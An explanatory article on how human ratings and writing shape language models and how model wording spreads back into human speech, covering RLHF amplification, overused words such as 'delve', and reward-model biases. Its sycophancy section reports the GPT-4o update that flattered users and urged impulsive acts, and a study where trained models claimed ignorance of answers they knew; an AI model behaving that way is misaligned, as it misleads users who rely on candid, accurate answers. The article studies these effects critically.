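# How human thought and AI output shape each other

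## How people and language models shape each other

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. The best-known product built on one is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. People ask language models for wording, facts, advice and opinions, and developers make the models out of what people have written and what people say they prefer. People and models therefore influence each other, and the result may be a feedback loop, in which a model changes how some people write or think, and those people then write the text and give the ratings that developers use to make the next model. The term also covers cases where the people a model has changed supply the data for its next reply.

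The word "meticulous" illustrates how a word choice can pass from people to a language model and back. A company hires people to compare pairs of draft answers. One draft praises "careful research", the other "meticulous research", and slightly more than half of the raters choose "meticulous", perhaps because it sounds more polished. Developers train the model to produce more of what raters pick, and the word appears in its output more often than in ordinary prose. A student asks the model to tidy a paragraph, and the revised version includes "meticulous". Some weeks later she uses the word herself, in conversation and in a blog post. A web crawler copies the post, and developers train the next model on it.

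This account of a word passing from raters to a model, then to speakers and back into a training set, combines findings from separate studies. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) found that raters slightly prefer scientific abstracts rich in the words a tuned model favours, but its test excluded the most notorious AI words. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found that "meticulous" became more common in unscripted podcast talk after ChatGPT's release. Neither study followed a word through the whole cycle. "Delve", the most famous AI word, fits the first step badly, because *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) found that raters marked down abstracts with that word in the first sentence.

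### From web pages to a chatbot

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict existing text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can reproduce grammar, facts and styles from the text, along with its writers' prejudices and favorite phrases.

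Much of that text comes from the web. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* describes how the company built a public training set from the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied web pages since 2007 and regularly releases new copies. Other teams had already used the same source. The people who wrote those pages were mostly writing for one another, without a model in mind.

A freshly pretrained model mostly just continues text. Given a question, it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further on sample dialogues, which teach it to respond to questions with answers. Preference training then makes preferred answers more likely. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare two or more answers to the same request and choose between them. Paying people to judge every answer in a long training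 run would be too expensive, so developers use the raters' choices to train a second program, the reward model. It gives each answer a score that in effect predicts how much raters would like it as a response to the request. The language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model.

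Training with a reward model can turn a slight preference into a noticeable habit. Juzek and Ward suspect that raters favour certain words so slightly that the preference is easy to overlook. But the reward model applies it to every answer it scores, so training pushes the language model in the same direction each time.

A score used in training can also favour words that nobody meant it to favour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how this happened when the company was training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. The score meant to encourage a playful style also gave higher marks to answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. These mentions became more common and spread to answers for users who had never chosen that personality. Many examples with goblins then ended up in the training data for a later model, where they could strengthen the habit. This loop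 ran inside the company and didn't depend on people elsewhere talking more about goblins.

### What a message changes inside a conversation

All of this happens before a user types anything. During an ordinary conversation, the parameters stay fixed, and the user's message changes the text that the model has to continue. The software passes the conversation so far to the model, usually with the company's own instructions at the top, and the model produces its reply word by word, with each word depending on the text before it. Someone who writes "My sister has obviously turned the family against me, how do I confront her?" is asserting that the sister is to blame as well as asking for advice. A reply that accepts this premise is a likely continuation, and it then becomes part of the text that the next reply depends on.

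A user's wording and beliefs can influence every later answer in a conversation, even though the model's parameters don't change. A new conversation starts without that influence unless the product saves notes about the user and adds them to later chats. The company may also store the conversation and use it to train a later version of the model.

### The four links

The circle has four links, each of which needs its own evidence: people influence the model, the model influences people's language, the model influences people's judgements, and the changed people influence the model in turn.

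Language models learn from people's writing and ratings, and neither is a neutral sample of human thought. Juzek and Ward point out that raters are a small group, often workers in the Global South, while much of the criticism of AI vocabulary has come from the Global North. People may also behave differently when they know that a machine will learn from them. *Role Reversals*, in Communications of the ACM, reports an experiment with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Participants who thought their choices would help train an AI system were more likely to reject unfair offers, and they gave up money to do so because they wanted to teach the system fairness.

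Language models can affect the words, phrases and style people use, but it is hard to tell internalisation from pasting. Internalisation is a person's use of a model's word, idea or bias when the model is no longer supplying it. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) notes that when an AI-sounding word appears in a text, a chatbot may have written it, or a person may have, after reading a lot of chatbot prose. Only the person's own use would be a change in human language. That study and the one by Yakura and colleagues therefore both use unscripted podcasts, because people in the middle of a conversation have nothing to paste from.

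A model can also change people's judgements, meaning what they believe, which option they choose and, over a longer period, how well they can judge without help. Reliance is acting on an AI's output, and over-reliance is following it when it is wrong. Language and judgement need separate treatment because one can change without the other. A person can pick up an adjective that a chatbot uses often without changing their mind, or drop a political opinion after talking to a chatbot without picking up any of its wording.

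The link from changed people back to the model is the least clear-cut. Someone who has absorbed a model's phrasing may use it in her own writing, which developers then collect as training data. A rater who reads chatbot prose all day may come to prefer it or tire of it, and either reaction changes the next round of ratings. But model text can also enter new training data when people simply post it, even if their own habits haven't changed. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) treats the loop through human feedback separately from the training of models on model output, which it calls autophagy (self-eating).

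There is plenty of AI text online to supply the posting route. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about a quarter of crawlable web pages held AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* gives 9% for June 2026, but that is the share of pages that one detector flagged, without a correction for the detector's mistakes. Developers could try to offset this with reference data, which is training data from outside the loop, such as human text that no model has shaped. Yakura and colleagues doubt that new human language can still serve as reference data, because if people have internalised a model's habits, even text they write without AI carries some of those habits.

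### A fast loop and a slow loop

Within a single conversation, a person and a model can influence each other in minutes, without any retraining. A user hints at an opinion, the model agrees, the user states it more firmly, and the firmer statement becomes part of the text the model responds to. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy, would drive this loop. Any effect that outlasts the conversation is on the user, not the model.

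The slow loop runs through successive models and a whole population. It takes at least months, because developers have to gather new text and ratings, train a model and release it, and people's writing or preferences shift only once enough of them have used it. The loop reaches widely because very many users talk to very few models. Yakura and colleagues compare this to early broadcasting, where a quirk at the centre goes out to everyone. A model's quirk can also reach people who never use a chatbot, through those who do.

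Findings about the fast loop do not carry over to the slow one. A conversation could entrench one person's false belief without affecting the next model, because a single chat is a tiny part of the training data. A whole language could also become more uniform even if no particular conversation goes wrong. The concern in both cases is lock-in, where one belief or style dominates and contrary evidence no longer dislodges it.

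The loop can also make a word less common. Once listeners recognise a word as a mark of AI writing, speakers may start to avoid it and developers may train models to use it less. Yakura and colleagues think something like this happened to some of the words they tracked.

### What recommender systems have in common with this

Researchers had already seen this kind of feedback loop in recommender systems, which suggest videos, products or routes. Pedreschi and colleagues had mainly these systems in mind when they developed the idea of human-AI coevolution, in which people and algorithms keep influencing each other. Users' choices become training data for a recommender. Its suggestions influence their next choices, which become data for the next round of training.

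One example is Leonia, a small town in New Jersey. In 2017 navigation apps steered drivers off congested highways and onto its narrow streets until residents could not get out of their driveways. The apps base their suggestions on travel times, which depend on the routes drivers take, and drivers take the routes the apps suggest. Another example is a simulation of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. Officers go where the program predicts the most crime, discover more crime there because they are looking there, and report it. Their reports feed the next prediction, and over time the simulated distribution of crime drifts away from the historical one.

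Librarians, friends and television advertisements influenced people's choices long before recommender systems did, but Pedreschi and colleagues consider the degree of influence new. Every large online platform uses recommender systems, which adapt to the individual, retrain quickly, and record what they suggested and what the user then did.

Language models only partly fit this picture. A recommender mostly selects from existing items and receives clicks or purchases in return. A language model generates wording and arguments that users can publish, and these can then become training data. Its influence is also much less well recorded. A video platform can log that it suggested a film and that the user watched it, but nobody logs when someone picks up a word from a chatbot and uses it in conversation months later.

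Even for recommenders, most research examines influence in only one direction. The data usually show what users chose but not what the system had just recommended to them, and outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain their systems. Pedreschi and colleagues call for records of the recommendations, users' reactions and the retraining in each cycle of the feedback loop. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) finds that the long-run effects of these loops are poorly understood and that published results often contradict each other.

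Evidence for one link is therefore not evidence for the whole loop. An experiment showing that people adopt a chatbot's word, for example, supports the link from model to language. It doesn't show whether those people write enough to matter, whether their text gets through the filters developers apply to web pages, or whether preference training then strengthens or removes the word. Solid evidence for all four links would make the loop plausible without showing how strong it is, because a link that transmits almost nothing weakens the whole loop, however strong the others are.

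### Offloading, dependence and fusion

The loops describe what passes between people and models, but they don't explain much about how one person relates to the model she uses every day. It helps to distinguish three relations here.

Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to an outside aid while keeping control of the task. For example, a cook might offload arithmetic by asking a chatbot to scale a recipe from four servings to eleven, but keep control by reading through the quantities and noticing that two cups of salt cannot be right.

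A person is dependent on a model when they remain a separate thinker but think worse, or not at all, without it. For example, an office worker who has let a chatbot draft every awkward email for two years may find, when the service is down, that he no longer knows how to begin one. Offloading may lead to dependence, but it doesn't have to, since the cook could still do her sums if she had to.

In fusion, a person and a model are parts of one thinking system. An example might be a woman who has planned her father's care with a chatbot for months. The chat contains his medicines, the doctors' remarks and her own half-formed worries. She thinks by adding to it, the chatbot arranges her thoughts, and she revises the arrangement. Her view of what to do next is arguably partly in her head and partly in the chat. Philosophers who defend the extended mind would take that description seriously, while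 others would say she is a user who depends heavily on the chatbot.

Switching the chatbot off would not settle the disagreement, because she would be as lost as the office worker. Proving that she and the model had shaped each other would not settle it either, because two friends who have exchanged letters for thirty years have also shaped each other and are still two people.

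## How human writing and ratings change a model

Preference training starts with a rater choosing between two answers. The choice doesn't show how much better the chosen answer was, or whether the rater liked its facts, its tone or one adjective. A reward model learns from these choices, and the language model learns from the reward model's scores. Both steps follow formulas simple enough to work through by hand, which show how far training can amplify a slight preference.

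### From a click to a changed model

The reward model usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a score, the reward, and that the chance of a rater picking A over B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(reward of A) / (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal rewards give 50%. A reward gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

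Developers know the raters' choices but not the rewards, so they adjust the reward model until the rewards it assigns make those choices as probable as possible under the formula. Suppose raters choose wording A over wording B 55% of the time. The best-fitting gap between the two rewards is the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or about 0.2. The gap would be the same whether every rater was close to indifferent or 55% loved A and 45% couldn't stand it.

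The developers then train the language model to earn high rewards without straying too far from the model they started with. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use the standard objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

average reward − beta × (distance from the original model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the trained model differ from those of the original. Beta is the price of moving. Without that term, the best policy would be to give the single highest-scoring answer every time. With it, the best policy is a compromise:

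trained probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / beta)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need scaling to add up to 100%. The formula describes the optimum, where moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that reward − beta × ln(trained probability / original probability) must be the same for every answer, and rearranging that gives the formula. Direct preference optimisation trains the model towards the same target.

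Before preference training, the model might fill a slot in an answer with wording A 10% of the time and wording B 90%, so the odds of A are 1 to 9. Dividing the reward gap of 0.2 by a beta of 0.1 gives an exponent of 2, so training multiplies the odds of A by exp(2), or about 7.4. The odds are then roughly 0.8 to 1, and the model uses A about 45% of the time.

The raters only chose which of two answers they liked better, and they favored A by a small margin. They weren't asked how often a model should use A, and the 45% depends at least as much on beta as on their choices. The same ratings would have moved A from 10% to about 12% with beta at 1, or to about 86% with beta at 0.05. A developer who lowers beta to make the model more helpful also strengthens the effect of every other small preference in the ratings.

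The formula describes an ideal end point that real training usually stops short of. Raters also score whole answers, so the reward model may learn to give higher scores for something that tends to accompany A, such as length or a confident tone, rather than for the wording itself. The worked example therefore shows how strong the amplification can be, but measuring it in a real model takes experiments.

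### Overused words

Juzek and Ward looked for the amplification by comparing two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one that had only been pretrained (Base) and one with further training that included direct preference optimisation (Instruct). They gave each model the first half of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, and had it write the rest. "Nuanced" went from 0.6 uses per million words in the Base text to 51.4 in the Instruct text, and "underscore" as a verb went from 4.3 to 124.9. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the Base model did, and 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors did in the real second halves.

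The percentages in this comparison look more precise than they are. Each model wrote a little over two million words, so 0.6 per million means that "nuanced" appeared only once or twice in the Base model's text, against more than a hundred times in Instruct's. The direction is clear, but the reported rise of 8,342% is so large mostly because the Base count is close to zero. Instruct had also gone through training other than preference training, but Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause because nobody has linked the other steps to overused words.

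To test that, they imitated the rating job. They had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and picked 30 pairs of versions similar in length, where one used many of the favoured words and the other used few. They recruited 400 people from English-speaking countries in the Global South to rate the pairs. Raters chose the version with more of the favoured words in 52.4% of the 4,039 ratings left after exclusions.

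Accounts of AI vocabulary rely heavily on that 52.4% figure, but it is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. The main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant supplied up to 20 of them. Juzek and Ward also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between abstracts. It gives the same figure, but its reported significance comes from a comparison with zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only about one and a half standard errors above 50%. The preference may well be real, but this experiment alone doesn't establish it.

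Of the words that Instruct favoured, "nuanced" increased the most, yet raters chose the version heavy in these words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% when it didn't. Perhaps by 2025 people had learned to associate the word with chatbots, while the earlier raters whose choices shaped Llama had not. Juzek and Ward make a similar guess and say that it needs more data.

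It is also unclear why raters would favour such words. Almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before language models, and raters tend to be young, so the models may be speeding up an ordinary generational change in vocabulary. The preference may instead come from the job itself, since someone paid to skim an unfamiliar abstract might take "intricate" as a sign of quality even if they would never use the word in their own conversation.

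### A preference for the familiar

The raters' taste for certain words may be one case of a broader taste for text that sounds like other text. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have met before and tend to judge easily processed statements as truer, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that raters carry the same tendencies into their work. They put the idea into the reward itself:

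reward = true quality + alpha × ln(original probability) + noise

The original probability is the probability a pretrained model gives the answer, used as a proxy for how typical the text is. If alpha is above zero, the more predictable of two equally good answers earns a higher reward.

*Verbalized Sampling* tests this on HelpSteer, a public set of answers with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs in which both answers to a request had the same correctness rating, and found that the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. Alpha was 0.57 when they measured predictability with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, and both values were statistically far from zero.

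Put into the formula for the trained model, this reward has a neat consequence. The original probability now appears twice, once on its own and once inside the reward, and the two combine into a power:

trained probability ∝ (original probability)^(1 + alpha / beta) × exp(true quality / beta)

Suppose the original model tells two equally good jokes 60% and 40% of the time. If alpha equals beta, the power is 2 and the split becomes 69 to 31. If alpha is four times beta, the power is 5 and the split becomes 88 to 12. The gap widens even though raters never compared the two jokes, because their general preference for the familiar amplifies the original difference. This narrowing of a model's output to its most likely answers is called mode collapse. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a model that answers five requests for a coffee joke with the same pun about a mugging.

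The size of alpha is harder to interpret than its sign. The estimate of 0.57 is based on the average probability per word, but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so the estimate shouldn't go straight into the exponent. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. Predictable text may be easier to follow, which is a good reason to call it helpful. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that the quality of machine text falls when the text is either very improbable or very probable. Some of the bias measured by the formula is probably a reasonable preference for clarity.

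Other work also suggests that models lose variety during preference training. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that training on sample answers preserved diversity and direct preference optimisation reduced it. Afterwards, for 40 to 79% of the questions in one benchmark, repeated answers to the same question all had the same meaning. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to other causes too, citing research in which the sample answers and the rigid chat format had already narrowed the output.

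Much of a model's variety survives training on human ratings. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with their probabilities, instead of the single answer most users ask for, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and the models recovered about two thirds of the pretrained version's diversity.

### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Training can amplify sycophancy in the same way it amplifies the use of an adjective. If people pick the agreeable answer slightly more often than its accuracy warrants, agreement earns a reward and the model learns to agree more. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website that collects votes on chatbot answers, lists sycophancy among the well-documented biases in preference data. The reward model can exaggerate such biases before it is used to train the language model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025)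 traces several biases of reward models to small regularities in their training data and concludes that the standard procedure magnifies them. The paper proposes adding pairs in which the answer with the biased feature loses. This reduced the reward models' average miscalibration, their mismatch with what people prefer, by only 6.9%.

Agreement differs from vocabulary in that the person rating the answer may be the one it agrees with. When a user complains about his sister, a hired rater has no stake in the quarrel, but the user who sees the thumbs-up button does.

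In April 2025 OpenAI gave that button more influence in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company describes what followed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update went out on April 24 and 25, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday, April 27. On Monday it began a return to the previous version, which took about a day.

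OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

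A new signal can do this without any change to the old one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. If thumbs make up a fifth of the total weight, the candid answer scores 0.14 higher overall. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores 0.10 higher. With beta at 0.1, raising the thumbs' share from a fifth to half means that training multiplies the odds of flattery by about 2.7 instead of dividing them by about 4. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

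User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to launch the model. The model did well in tests on stored questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model because of the users' response. Measuring whether people like a model is a poor way to check one that has learned to please them. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

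OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it has not shown what the update would have done without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Still, the episode is unusually direct evidence that people's feedback can change a model, because the company itself names ordinary users' ratings as a likely cause of the sycophancy.

### Beliefs from documents and from first-person text

Besides ratings, models also learn from what people write, including what they write about people who use AI. Companies publish reports on how customers use their chatbots and how criminals misuse them, journalists write about chatbot use too, and much of this becomes training text. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) tested whether such descriptions change how a model treats people.

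Kumar and colleagues started from 1,625 realistic situations, such as a researcher using an AI assistant to survey a field. They had a model write news articles, policy briefs, forum threads and other documents about these situations in four versions that differed only in the users' usual motive. In the prosocial version, researchers survey the literature to make findings accessible to others, while in the antisocial version they do it to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders. In the other two, the motives are honest self-advancement and simply getting the task done. They then trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on more than 12,000 documents each.

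Afterwards the antisocial copies attributed bad intent to 78% of harmless requests, and none of the others did so for more than 2%. In a trust game, each model had $10 and could send some of it to another player, who would receive triple that amount and could return a share or keep everything. After seeing a record of ten exchanges in which the other player had exploited people, the antisocial copies sent an average of $0.08. They sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return, so their caution was more about people than about bad odds.

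Other results were mixed. When the models had no record of the other player, both the prosocial and the antisocial copies sent more money than the original Qwen, although the antisocial ones scored lower on a trust questionnaire. In a second model, OLMo, antisocial training reduced the money sent but slightly raised the return the model predicted. In this research, a "belief" is a pattern in a model's answers and choices, and these patterns aren't always consistent with each other.

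The antisocial copies flattered users less than any other version. This was also unexpected, because they assumed more often that a user wanted validation, and earlier research had linked that assumption to flattery. A low opinion of users seems to make a model less sycophantic.

Real training text doesn't present a single motive as established fact, so these experiments are much cruder than ordinary training. But Kumar and colleagues found that the models' statements about users shifted even when antisocial documents made up only 1% of the text in this added round of training. That makes the effect harder to attribute to an overwhelming amount of such text.

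Developers also train models on first-person examples to give a chatbot a warm manner or a companion app a personality. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, borrowed a prediction from cognitive therapy. In the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory, a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's passing thoughts, ways of coping and explanations of events. If the theory also applies to language models, training a model only on the passing thoughts should change its ways of coping and its explanations of events too.

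Researchers trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions reflected one of six beliefs about oneself: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The reactions hardly ever used the words that name a belief. The models then took a questionnaire written by clinicians, which offered six replies to each situation, one per belief. Before training, the models chose the reply matching the trained belief one time in six. After training, they chose it 14 to 24 percentage points more often, even on kinds of questions the training had not covered. Training on neutral reactions to the same events had no comparable effect.

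The change also affected tasks unrelated to feelings. Models trained on reactions from the "incapable" belief were about three to six times as likely as those trained on the opposite belief to say "I don't know" to factual questions that they had answered correctly. A developer who wanted a modest-sounding assistant could end up with one that fails to answer questions it could get right.

The size of the shift also depended on how the reactions were presented. In one Llama model it was 22 points when they appeared as the model's own replies, 16.5 when they appeared as the thoughts of a man called Sam, and 11.2 when they appeared as examples on a therapy worksheet. Labelling the sentences as someone else's therefore weakened the effect but did not remove it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a related effect with fiction, where AI assistants absorb traits from the human characters who resemble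 them.

### How much of the signal is still human

Models increasingly write some of the text and make some of the choices, so the influence does not run only from people to models.

Machine text is easiest to see on the web, where Visokay and colleagues estimate that it accounts for about a quarter of crawlable pages. That estimate doesn't give the share in any company's training data, since developers filter what they collect. Human and machine text were also mixing before chatbots. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) cites research showing that machine translation already accounted for a substantial part of the multilingual web. Translation systems introduced distortions too. They translated "president" into French as the masculine *président*, rather than *présidente*, even more often than the imbalance in their data would suggest. The theory of model collapse addresses what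 happens when models train on such output repeatedly.

OpenAI also trains its models on machine text deliberately. Before using any ratings, it trains them on ideal responses that it says come from "humans or existing models". A habit can pass from an old model to a new one this way without any person adopting it.

The ratings can come from a language model. A developer shows it two answers, asks which is better and uses its choice in place of a human rater's. This is cheap and fast, and avoids fatigue, but AI judges have biases. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* collects the known ones. AI judges favour answers in a certain position, longer answers and their own writing. The preference for their own writing may be a preference for any text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. They also favour models related to them by training data or lineage, and one study found that an AI judge of creative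 writing preferred typical AI style to human unpredictability.

A small shift in taste has a large effect because of the exponent. In the earlier example, raters who chose A 55% of the time moved it from 10% to 45%. An AI judge that chose A 60% of the time would move it to about 86%. A single AI judge also applies the same quirk to every pair, whereas human raters differ from one another and a developer can hire different ones.

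*Is the Judge Its Twin?* finds that the later stages of training make a model's writing more predictable but barely change which texts it prefers as a judge. Any preference a judge has for predictable text would therefore come mostly from earlier training, when it learned to predict what people write, rather than from its preference training.

Raters who secretly consult a chatbot are harder to detect. Their answers count as human judgements but reflect the chatbot's preferences. Inattentive raters may be especially tempted to do this. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of their 400 paid participants, 158 of them for failing attention checks that plainly stated which button to press, though these failures don't show that anyone used AI. Counting the raters who do would require access to the companies' own rating operations, and Juzek and Ward complain that all the major companies obscure how these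 work.

Users' own chats are the remaining source. In the GPT-4o update, clicks from ordinary conversations went into training. Whether a company also trains on the text of a chat depends on its terms and often on a setting in the user's account. The French site deliberately collects both prompts and votes and releases them openly for research and training. Its creators warn that a vote may reflect things that have little to do with quality. People may find an answer more reliable because it arrived faster, which depends partly on the server, or they may judge it by its opening sentences.

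### People who know they are training an AI

Even careful raters who work without AI help know what their choices are for, and in the Ultimatum Game experiments that knowledge changed how people chose. In the first experiment, reported in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people respond to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from an AI and half from other participants. The researchers told 110 of the participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. This group rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the other participants did, but treated fair offers the same way. Whether an offer came from a person or an AI made no significant difference.

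Participants received only 5% of the outcome of one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 put at most 15 cents at risk. The training group also saw a picture of a webcam on the screen as a reminder, and people who feel watched may behave more righteously whether or not an AI is learning from them. Self-interest was a more obvious explanation, since these participants expected to face the AI later with more money at stake. The second experiment therefore added a group whose AI would only deal with other people, and that group also rejected unfair offers more often.

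In a follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), the same researchers had participants train an AI that would later respond to proposals from the participants themselves or from others. Accepting low offers would earn a participant money at once and also teach the AI to accept low offers in the next round. Participants still rejected low offers. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people who train an AI rely more on intuition than on calculation.

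Ratings from people who want to set a good example are a biased record of how people behave. They may be a better guide to how people want a machine to behave, which is arguably what preference training is for. Problems arise when a company treats these ratings as a record of actual behavior, for instance by using a model trained on them to predict what customers will do.

Raters who change their behavior while training an AI may not change back afterwards. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers invited people to play again and told them that no AI would learn from their choices this time. Those who had previously trained an AI still rejected unfair offers more often than those who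 hadn't.

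## How models' wording spreads into human language

Training an AI can change people's habits, and so can using one. Researchers have mostly looked for such changes in people's words, because words are easy to count. But counts from written text also include words a model supplied.

*Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) compares recent engineering abstracts with those from 2022 to find words that have suddenly become common. The share of abstracts with at least one of 66 rare marker words was 17.2 percentage points higher in 2024 than in 2022. Averaging this increase with a similar figure for common words gives an estimate that language models influenced 15.3% of abstracts in 2024. The same method gives 26.9% for 2025. Neither estimate shows whether writers pasted the words from a model's output or had picked them up and used them on their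 own.

*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) finds that words chatbots overuse, such as equivalents of "emphasize" and "innovative", became more common in news writing in most of the languages after ChatGPT's release, while matched comparison words did not. This correlation doesn't establish that chatbots caused the change.

Yakura and colleagues largely avoided the ambiguity by using unscripted podcasts, but they first had to establish which words were the model's.

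### Scoring a model's favourite words

Yakura and colleagues took texts that people had written before ChatGPT and had GPT models polish, improve or clarify them. They then counted the share of documents containing each word before and after. If p is that share, the odds of the word are p/(1 − p), and its GPT score is

GPT score = ln(odds in the edited texts) − ln(odds in the original texts)

If a word appears in 1 of every 1,000 original abstracts and in 50 of every 1,000 edited ones, its odds rise from about 0.001 to 0.053, which gives a score of about 4. "Delve" scores above 4. "Underscore", "boast" and "meticulous" score above 2.5, so editing multiplied their odds by more than 12.

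The main score uses scientific abstracts and three models released before GPT-4o. Nobody knows how often people used each model, for which texts, or with which instructions, so Yakura and colleagues calculated the score under 1,000 random weightings and took the median.

### "Delve" in unscripted speech

The podcast collection began with 1.4 million English-language episodes from 2017 to April 2026. The researchers kept only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking. They also trained a classifier to recognise spontaneous talk from the audio, using human ratings that took account of hesitations, repetitions and filler words. This left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of conversation. They transcribed everything with the same software because YouTube's own transcripts showed a sudden rise in "um" around May 2020, probably after YouTube changed its transcription software.

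People might have started saying "delve" more even without ChatGPT, so comparing speech before and after its release wouldn't be enough to show its effect. Yakura and colleagues therefore used the synthetic-control method, which builds a comparison for "delve" from other words. They started with words that GPT models neither favour nor avoid, then removed the 20 closest to "delve" in meaning, because people who say "delve" more may say those words less. From the rest, they chose the 100 whose use had followed the most similar path over the six years before ChatGPT. A weighted average of these words' use tracks that of "delve" up to November 2022, and its later path estimates how the use of "delve" would have changed without ChatGPT.

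Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above this estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 22 to 63%. The researchers ran the same procedure on each of the 100 comparison words, and none departed as strongly from its own estimate. This gives a p-value of 0.010, the lowest possible with this test. "Delve" was also 31% above the estimate in business podcasts and 32% above in education podcasts, though the education result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. It was only 9% above the estimate in a sample of all kinds of podcasts, and 7% below it in sports podcasts.

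The increase extended beyond "delve". Of the 36 words with the highest GPT scores, 28 became more common after ChatGPT's release relative to their stand-ins, 13 of them clearly. The other eight declined, two of them clearly, including "underscore", so a high score doesn't guarantee that people will adopt a word. When the researchers reran the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in one of 28 earlier months, the effect disappeared. This makes it less likely that the increase was just part of a trend already under way.

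The podcast data don't show who used a chatbot, so the result estimates the release's total effect on podcast speech, including words speakers picked up second-hand. The estimate also assumes that the release didn't affect the comparison words, which Yakura and colleagues admit they can't guarantee.

### Why "delve" fell and "meticulous" stayed

The gap between the actual and estimated use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then closed. By the last six months of the data, actual use was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts, 30% below in business podcasts and 35% below in the general sample. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their estimates.

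One possible reason is that the models changed. When GPT-3.5 edited abstracts from the preprint site arXiv, it multiplied the odds of "delve" appearing by about 380. The figure was about 100 for GPT-4 Turbo and 40 for GPT-4o, and GPT-5 used the word slightly less than the human authors did. People who read chatbot text now see "delve" far less often than they did in 2023.

The other possible reason is embarrassment. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) finds that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in arXiv abstracts after March and April 2024, when researchers publicly identified them as signs of AI writing. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers also started to avoid such words, because word choice signals who you are and whether you mean what you say. They worry that this could hurt non-native speakers, who may rely on a chatbot for formal English and then seem less competent because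 of its vocabulary.

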